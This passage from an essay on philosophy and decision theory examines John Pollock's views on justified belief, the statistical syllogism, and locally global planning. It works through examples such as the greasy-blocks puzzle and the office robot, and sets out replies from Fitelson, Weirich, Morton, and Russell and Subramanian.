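If the threshold is 0.99 and the father is 0.999 confident of each daughter, his belief that he has three daughters meets the threshold. It would do so even if his errors were not independent, because three uncertainties of 0.001 add up to only 0.003. A father whose confidence of each daughter barely met the threshold would have good reason to doubt the total.

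The apple example is a bigger problem for Pollock than for the Bayesian. Someone who misidentifies one object in ten should expect about ten mistakes in a hundred, so she should not believe that there are 100 apples. Yet under the weakest-link rule, applied by itself, the belief that there are 100 apples is as well justified as each identification. Pollock could reply that the rule applies only when there are no other relevant arguments, and that her error rate provides one. If so, he and the Bayesian agree that she should not trust the exact count, and the example is not an objection to Bayesianism.

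### Background beliefs and withdrawn evidence

Pollock thought that agents should use probabilities in making decisions. But he held that an agent takes its background beliefs for granted when it does so, which amounts to giving them a probability of 1. Suppose someone is considering a pleasant trip that will take her over a bridge, and she justifiably believes that the bridge is safe. Pollock argued that if she gave this belief a probability even slightly below 1, she would stay at home, because the small chance of death would outweigh the pleasure of the trip.

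A small enough chance of death does not outweigh the value of the trip unless death is infinitely bad, and nobody who crosses a road to buy an ice cream treats it that way. If the trip is worth $50 to her and she counts her death as a loss of $10 million, the trip is worth taking as long as the chance of a fatal collapse is below about 1 in 200,000. The expected loss is ten cents if the chance is 1 in 100 million, but $10,000 if it is 1 in 1,000, in which case she ought to stay at home.

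Pollock's argument about effort is stronger. Her trip also depends on the brakes, the tires, the other drivers and many other things, and she can't work out an expected loss for each, so she has to ignore most of them. But a risk can be too small to be worth thinking about without being zero. If she gave the bridge's safety a probability of 1, she would see no point in paying even a cent for an inspection.

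Pollock also objected that an agent who conditionalizes can never withdraw evidence. Conditionalizing on "this jelly bean is red" gives it a probability of 1, and no later conditionalization can lower that, even if she discovers that the room has red lighting. The usual reply is to use Richard Jeffrey's rule, by which an experience can raise the probability of E to some number q below 1, and the new probability of P is prob(P | E) × q + prob(P | not-E) × (1 − q). Jonathan Weisberg argued that this is not enough, because if the agent at first treats the colors of the bean and the light as independent, applying the rule to "the bean is red" keeps them independent, so learning about the light does not change her confidence that the bean is red. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replied that Weisberg had applied the rule to the wrong set of propositions, and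 *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) also defends a more targeted use of it. For example, suppose the agent starts with probabilities of 0.5 for a red bean and 0.1 for red light, and her experience raises the probability of "the bean is red or the light is red" from 0.55 to 0.99. By Jeffrey's rule, her confidence in a red bean rises to 0.9, and it falls back to 0.5 when she learns that the light is red. But the rule does not determine which proposition her experience bears on, so Miller treats conditionalization as only part of a Bayesian account of learning from perception.

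### The statistical syllogism

An agent that does not conditionalize still needs a way to infer beliefs about particular cases from general statistics. Pollock's rule for this is the statistical syllogism. If c is a G, and the probability of a G being an F is above 0.5, that is a defeasible reason to believe that c is an F. The higher the probability, the stronger the reason. Pollock thought we rely on such reasoning whenever we accept testimony, since we know that most, but not all, testimony of certain kinds is true. He restricted the rule to projectible properties, meaning those whose observed cases support conclusions about unobserved ones.

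The rule also explains what goes wrong in the lottery with a million tickets. The agent has a strong reason to believe that ticket 1 will lose. But it has equally strong reasons to believe that each of the others will lose, and together these imply that ticket 1 will win. The reasons defeat one another, so the agent should not believe that any particular ticket will lose.

Fitelson offered a counterexample in which Jim, a 35-year-old American man, has tested positive for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 men of his age. The test is wrong for 1 in 1,000 men who have the disease and 1 in 1,000 who don't. Among 10 million such men, 1,000 have the disease, and 999 of them test positive. Of the 9,999,000 healthy men, 9,999 also test positive. So 9,999 of the 10,998 men with positive results are healthy, and Jim's chance of being healthy is about 0.91. According to the statistical syllogism, his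 positive result is therefore a reason to believe that he does not have the disease. Fitelson found this hard to accept because the result lowered Jim's chance of being healthy, which was 0.9999 before the test. Bayesians can say that Jim is probably still healthy given the result, but that the result is evidence against his being healthy. Fitelson saw no obvious way for Pollock to explain the case.

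Pollock paired the statistical syllogism with a principle that helps here, called subproperty defeat. It says that more specific information about c undercuts the original inference if it makes F less probable. Before the test, Jim had a reason to believe he was healthy, based on the 0.9999 probability of health for men of his age. The positive result undercuts that reason and leaves only a weaker one, based on the probability of 0.91. So Pollock's theory treats the result as bad news and leaves Jim with the right chance of being healthy. Fitelson's example still shows that "a reason to believe" is a misleading name for a fact that merely leaves a conclusion probable.

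The case is a bigger problem for Pollock when combined with his view of background beliefs. If 0.9 is enough for justified belief, as in the example of the apples, Jim is justified in believing that he is healthy. If he then gives that belief a probability of 1 when deciding what to do, he will see no reason to take a second test. But if the second test's errors were independent of the first's, a second positive result would reduce his chance of being healthy to about 0.01.

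## Can an agent in the real world maximize expected utility?

Jim can either take a second test or not, and he could compare the expected values of these two acts by hand. Classical decision theory treats every choice as a comparison of separate acts. Pollock argued in *Against Optimality* that real agents should compare plans rather than acts, and that there is usually no best plan.

### From acts to plans

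Pollock imagined an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. The agent could load both at once, but this might damage the springs. Suppose that delivering the gold is worth 10, delivering the silver is worth 6, each trip costs 1, and overloading the truck causes damage of 4 on average.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Gold alone | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Silver alone | 6 − 1 = 5 |
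| Both on one trip | 16 − 1 − 4 = 11 |
| Two trips, one for each | 9 + 5 = 14 |

The overloaded trip is the best single trip, but an agent with time for two trips should take the gold on one and the silver on the other. Pollock concluded that an agent should choose among plans, which are groups of actions that it evaluates as a unit. Taking just the gold on one trip is rational only because that trip is part of a good plan.

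A classical decision theorist can reply that the value of taking the gold alone depends on what happens next. If the agent is sure to come back for the silver, taking the gold first is worth 14. But the agent hasn't yet decided whether to come back, so to value the first trip it has to consider both trips together, which means comparing plans. A decision theorist who is willing to treat whole plans as options can accept this, and Pollock thought Leonard Savage had already suggested treating them that way.

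### Why there is usually no best plan

Suppose that an agent should adopt a plan if no competing plan has a higher expected value. Two plans can compete even when an agent could carry out both. Pollock's example is an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. It could deliver a copy to each, but the second delivery would be wasted effort. He therefore counted two plans as competitors if doing both is worth less than doing just one.

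Suppose delivering one copy has a utility of 12, and the trips to offices 1 and 2 reduce utility by 2 and 4 respectively. Delivering only to office 1 is then worth 10, only to office 2 is worth 8, and to both is worth 6. These plans compete, and delivering only to office 1 looks best.

But the robot could also recharge its battery, which is worth 5. The plan "deliver to office 2, then recharge" is worth 13. It competes with delivering to office 1, because making both deliveries and recharging would be worth only 11. The robot should therefore not adopt the plan to deliver to office 1, which has a better competitor. It should not adopt the plan worth 13 either, because "deliver to office 1, then recharge" is worth 15. That plan loses to one that goes to office 2, recharges and runs a further errand worth 4, for a total of 17. As long as there is another useful step to add, every plan has a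 better competitor, and the robot should never adopt any plan.

One could object that recharging has nothing to do with the delivery. Pollock answered that the two trips with the truck also have separate goals, so a ban on combining unrelated plans would exclude the best way of moving the gold and silver. His answer counts against a ban, but not against a milder rule that the robot should compare the two deliveries while keeping everything else the same. Under that rule, the office 1 delivery has the higher expected value, 10 against 8 without the recharge and 15 against 13 with it. So the example shows that agents can't compare plans of different scope by their expected values alone, but it doesn't show that there is no best plan of a given scope.

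### Universal plans

A universal plan has the widest possible scope. It specifies what to do in every possible situation for the rest of the agent's existence, so nothing can be added to it. Pollock agreed that it makes sense to compare universal plans by their expected values.

Even an agent with unlimited computing power may have no best option to choose. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a puzzle that Pollock published in 1983 about when to drink EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. For someone who will live forever, waiting another day is always better, but never drinking the wine is worst of all.

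Mortal agents do not face this problem, but Pollock thought they could not construct a universal plan. Suppose an agent distinguishes situations by only 300 yes-or-no properties. A universal plan must then cover 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. An agent that had dealt with a billion situations every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27. According to Pollock, Savage considered choosing between universal plans but rejected the idea because the world is too complex.

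One instruction can cover a vast number of situations, so the number of situations alone doesn't show that an agent couldn't have instructions for all of them. "If the battery is low, recharge it" covers half of the 10^90 situations, whatever the other 299 properties are. Pollock recognized this, but he thought it preposterous to expect such general instructions to cover everything a real agent might encounter.

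### The greasy blocks

Pollock illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle. There are 300 numbered blocks on a table and 300 buttons with matching numbers. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the matching block. The player gets $100 for each block removed. Each block has a 0.5 probability of being greasy. The arm always succeeds with a clean block, but only one time in ten with a greasy one. On each of 300 turns, the player can push one button or do nothing. Between turns she can pay $1 to see which blocks are still on the table.

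The best plan, which everyone Pollock asked found quickly, is to push each button once and never look. The first push of any button succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth $55 − $2 = $53 on average. Pushing all 300 buttons is worth 300 × $53 = $15,900. A second push of the same button is worth at most 0.1 × $100 − $2 = $8, because a block that is still there must be greasy. Since no push is worth more than $53 and there are only 300 turns, no plan has an expected value above $15,900.

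A universal plan for this game would need an instruction for every state of knowledge the player could reach. Pollock put the number of states at more than 10^744. This is too high, because he in effect allowed up to 300 pushes of every button, when the game allows only 300 in total. There are still about 10^179 ways to distribute up to 300 pushes among 300 buttons, and each leaves the player in a different state of knowledge.

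Pollock surveyed the planning programs of the early 2000s and reported that none could solve the puzzle. *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning* explains why. Some programs needed a map of all the possible states. Others had to compare every promising sequence of pushes, and the 300 buttons can be pushed in about 10^614 equally good orders. Dividing the puzzle into 300 one-block puzzles does not obviously help, because the best plan for a single block includes looking at the table and trying again, which wastes turns when there are fresh blocks to try. Pollock had more hope for programs that build a rough plan out of small pieces and then repair it. He thought some of these might have returned the right plan, but they could not have shown that it was the best.

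Later planning programs avoid listing all the states. *Planning Tutorial* (Geffner and Bonet, 2016) describes planners that start from a set of variables and the ways actions change them, then search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the number of variables. POMCP, an algorithm that David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010, plans only from the agent's current state of knowledge, by simulating possible futures at random. It could play a version of Pac-Man with about 10^56 states. So an agent may still be able to plan well when the number of possible states is enormous, provided it plans mainly for the states it is likely to reach. Pollock gave a similar explanation of why people find his puzzle easy.

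The puzzle also shows that a limited agent can sometimes prove its plan is best with a short argument that covers all the rival plans at once. Pollock did not deny this, and he allowed that optimizing makes sense in what planning researchers call toy problems, where the possible moves, probabilities and payoffs are few or simple enough to describe completely. His claim was about agents such as a rover on an unknown planet, which cannot start with a complete list of moves, probabilities or payoffs.

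### Locally global planning

Such an agent keeps learning things that affect its plans. A rover, for example, might see a sandstorm coming and need shelter. An agent can't rethink all its plans each time, just as a person can't replan her whole life to make a sandwich. Pollock therefore thought an agent should make local plans, each aimed at a particular goal, and judge them by what they contribute to its master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out.

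The master plan is far smaller than a universal plan because it covers only the situations that the local plans mention. Thirty local plans with ten steps each give a master plan of 300 instructions. If each instruction depends on a separate condition, a universal plan would have to cover all 2^300 combinations of those conditions.

Pollock called his theory locally global planning. Its central principle is that it is rational to make a change C to a master plan M if and only if

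EV(MΔC) > EV(M),

where MΔC is the master plan after the change. Suppose the truck's agent has so far adopted only the plan of taking the gold and silver together, which is worth 11. Then it thinks of making two trips. If it simply added a trip for the gold to its master plan, it would pay 1 for a journey that achieves nothing, and the same goes for the silver. But if it deletes the overloaded trip and adds both of the others, the value of the master plan rises from 11 to 14, so it should make that change.

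The principle also handles the example of the two offices. If the master plan already includes recharging the battery, delivering to office 1 adds 10 to the plan's value and delivering to office 2 adds 8. The recharge no longer distorts the comparison, because it is part of the plan in both cases.

Pollock therefore kept expected value but dropped the requirement to maximize it, so his agent never has to establish that no better plan exists. The agent starts with no plans, adopts changes that improve on what it has, and follows its current master plan when it has to act. Because its reasoning never ends, it may later have to reverse any decision it has not yet carried out.

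This resembles what Herbert Simon called satisficing, in which an agent sets a threshold and accepts a plan that reaches it. Suppose a player of the greasy-blocks game sets her threshold at $10,000 and has so far thought only of pushing 100 buttons, which is worth $5,300. A satisficer would reject that plan, but Pollock's agent would adopt it for now because it is better than doing nothing. If she then thinks of pushing 189 buttons, which is worth $10,017, a satisficer would accept that plan and be content with it, but Pollock's agent would switch to pushing all 300 if that occurred to her. Pollock also objected that nobody can set the threshold well without already knowing how good the best plan is. No plan would reach a threshold of $16,000, and with a threshold of $10,000 the player gives up almost $5,900 for no reason. This objection is less serious because Simon allowed agents to raise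 the threshold when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are not.

### What the theory assumes

Improving a master plan piece by piece is practical only if plans do not interfere with one another too much. Pollock made four assumptions:

1. When an agent plans for a goal, the rough plan it produces normally has a positive expected value.
2. The expected value of two merged plans is ordinarily the sum of their separate expected values.
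3. An agent can discover the exceptions with a feasible amount of reasoning.
4. It can often remove the interference by repairing its plans, without starting again.

Pollock defended the second assumption by arguing that it is reasonable to treat two things as unconnected unless there is reason to think otherwise. Much then depends on the third assumption. An agent with thirty plans might manage to check all 435 pairs for conflicts, but some conflicts involve many plans at once. Someone with $100 and ten plans that cost $15 each will find no conflict between any two of them, or even among any six. A running total of her spending would reveal the problem, but she has to know which totals to keep. Pollock conceded that it remained to be seen whether a program could detect interference efficiently. He had not built one, because he thought the theory needed more work first.

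The principle also leaves two gaps. First, an agent can use it to decide whether to accept a change that it has thought of, but not which changes to look for, and Pollock said that a complete theory would have to cover this. Second, a series of changes can end badly even if each one satisfies the principle. The immortal owner of a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves her master plan each evening by deciding to drink the wine tomorrow instead of today. Unless she foresees that she will keep doing this, every change satisfies the principle, and she never drinks the wine.

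### Maximizing as a standard

Paul Weirich, a decision theorist at the University of Missouri, replied to Pollock that limited agents could still optimize if they did so only among salient options. He thought this would have the virtues of locally global planning without some of its drawbacks.

Pollock's and Weirich's proposals are close. Suppose an agent's master plan for a truck trip includes a stop for gas, and the agent learns of two cheaper stations, one of which would save $2 and the other $5. Pollock's principle, taken literally, makes either switch rational, whereas Weirich's agent must choose the station that saves $5. Pollock would probably have agreed, since he held that the better of two local plans is the one that adds more to the master plan. But then his agent also maximizes over the options it is considering, and his theory adds an instruction to keep looking for more.

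In *Change in the Decision Sciences*, Weirich (2018) treats maximization as a standard for evaluating decisions, not as a procedure for making them. A choice that falls short of the maximum is irrational unless the agent has a good excuse, and real agents often do. The agent may be unable to identify the best option, the decision may not be important enough to justify the effort, or there may be no best option, as with EverBetter Wine. An efficient method for finding the best option removes an excuse, so someone who knows the short argument about the greasy blocks has no excuse for pushing only 189 buttons.

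Pollock's arguments about impossible searches do little to weaken this view, because it doesn't tell anyone to carry out the search. But the standard gives little help when an agent has an excuse for not meeting it, and agents in the real world have one most of the time. A rover that can't identify the best route has an excuse for not taking it, but it still needs some way to choose among the routes it has found.

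Weirich partly adapts the standard to limited agents. He shows that an agent can rank its options correctly by considering only their consequences and ignoring whatever its choice won't change. For example, someone choosing between two flights can leave out everything that happened before today, and Pollock's robot can ignore the recharge when comparing the two offices. This greatly reduces the work. But Weirich's model assumes that the agent can identify the relevant considerations without effort, and identifying them may be the hardest part for a rover on unfamiliar ground.

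### Do the procedures save effort?

Adam Morton raised a different doubt in his review of Pollock's book, which was that Pollock's procedures may not make good use of an agent's resources in combination, even if each does so separately. Pollock's agent calculates carefully when evaluating small plans but lets its overall direction in life develop loosely, without trying to optimize it. A student who followed this pattern might plan each week's work very well but be studying for a degree she should never have started. Morton accepted that any compromise between detailed calculation and overall direction will sometimes fail, but he complained that Pollock had not shown that Pollock's own compromise fails less often, or less badly, than others would.

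Morton also thought that taking one's limits into account can make decisions more work. Someone buying a paperback at an airport would apparently have to treat each book as part of a structured plan and compare these plans against the outline of a much larger plan for her life. Morton admitted that this objection was partly unfair, since Pollock argued at each stage that the computations were manageable.

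Morton's point about human slips also matters here, because the procedure that would be best if carried out perfectly may not be the best one to attempt. Suppose a person gets each step right with a probability of 0.98, and a single mistake makes the result worthless. A 20-step procedure that would yield 10 succeeds about 67% of the time, so it is worth about 6.7. A 5-step procedure that would yield 8 succeeds about 90% of the time, so it is worth about 7.2.

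In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad discusses a general form of the worry about added work. If an agent should take into account the time and effort that thinking takes, it has to decide how much to think. That decision also takes thought, so the agent must decide how much to think about it, and so on.

### The best program

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian offer a way to stop this regress in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They agree with Pollock that perfect rationality is impossible outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes time. They also reject finding the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, since that is often harder than the original problem. Instead, they optimize the agent's program. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in its environment.

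One of their illustrations is an automated mail sorter. A letter arrives every second, and the machine has to discard any it can't deal with in time. A program that reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes two seconds for each will correctly sort about 50 letters out of 100. A program that reads 90% correctly and takes one second will sort 90, so it is better even though it makes more mistakes. The machine doesn't have to calculate how long to spend on each letter, because its designer has already decided that.

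Bounded optimality also answers Pollock's objection that there is no best plan to find. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, only finitely many programs can run on a given machine, so at least one of them must be as good as any other. They prove that they can find such a program for a simple class of machines, but a designer who wanted the best program for a planetary rover would face a search at least as hard as the ones Pollock described. Bounded optimality also gives a clear meaning to Morton's question about Pollock's compromise, which neither Pollock nor Morton could answer. The question is whether a program that follows locally global planning would do better than its rivals on the same machine and in the same environment.

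If the best design depends on the machine, norms should also differ for agents with different kinds of minds. In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds*, Thorstad complains that the standard picture of rationality makes the same demands of toddlers, teenagers and toads. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, he also defends norms for limited agents against the charge, pressed by Jennifer Carr among others, that they depend too much on context or convention. Morton (2010) agrees that a theory of bounded rationality must address in detail how human beings fall short, but doubts that it should consist of rules. Scaled-down versions of optimizing theories can still require an enormous amount of computation, so he prefers to describe what limited agents can hope to achieve and the virtues that help them achieve it. That would give Pollock much less than he wanted, since nobody could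 program an agent from a list of virtues.
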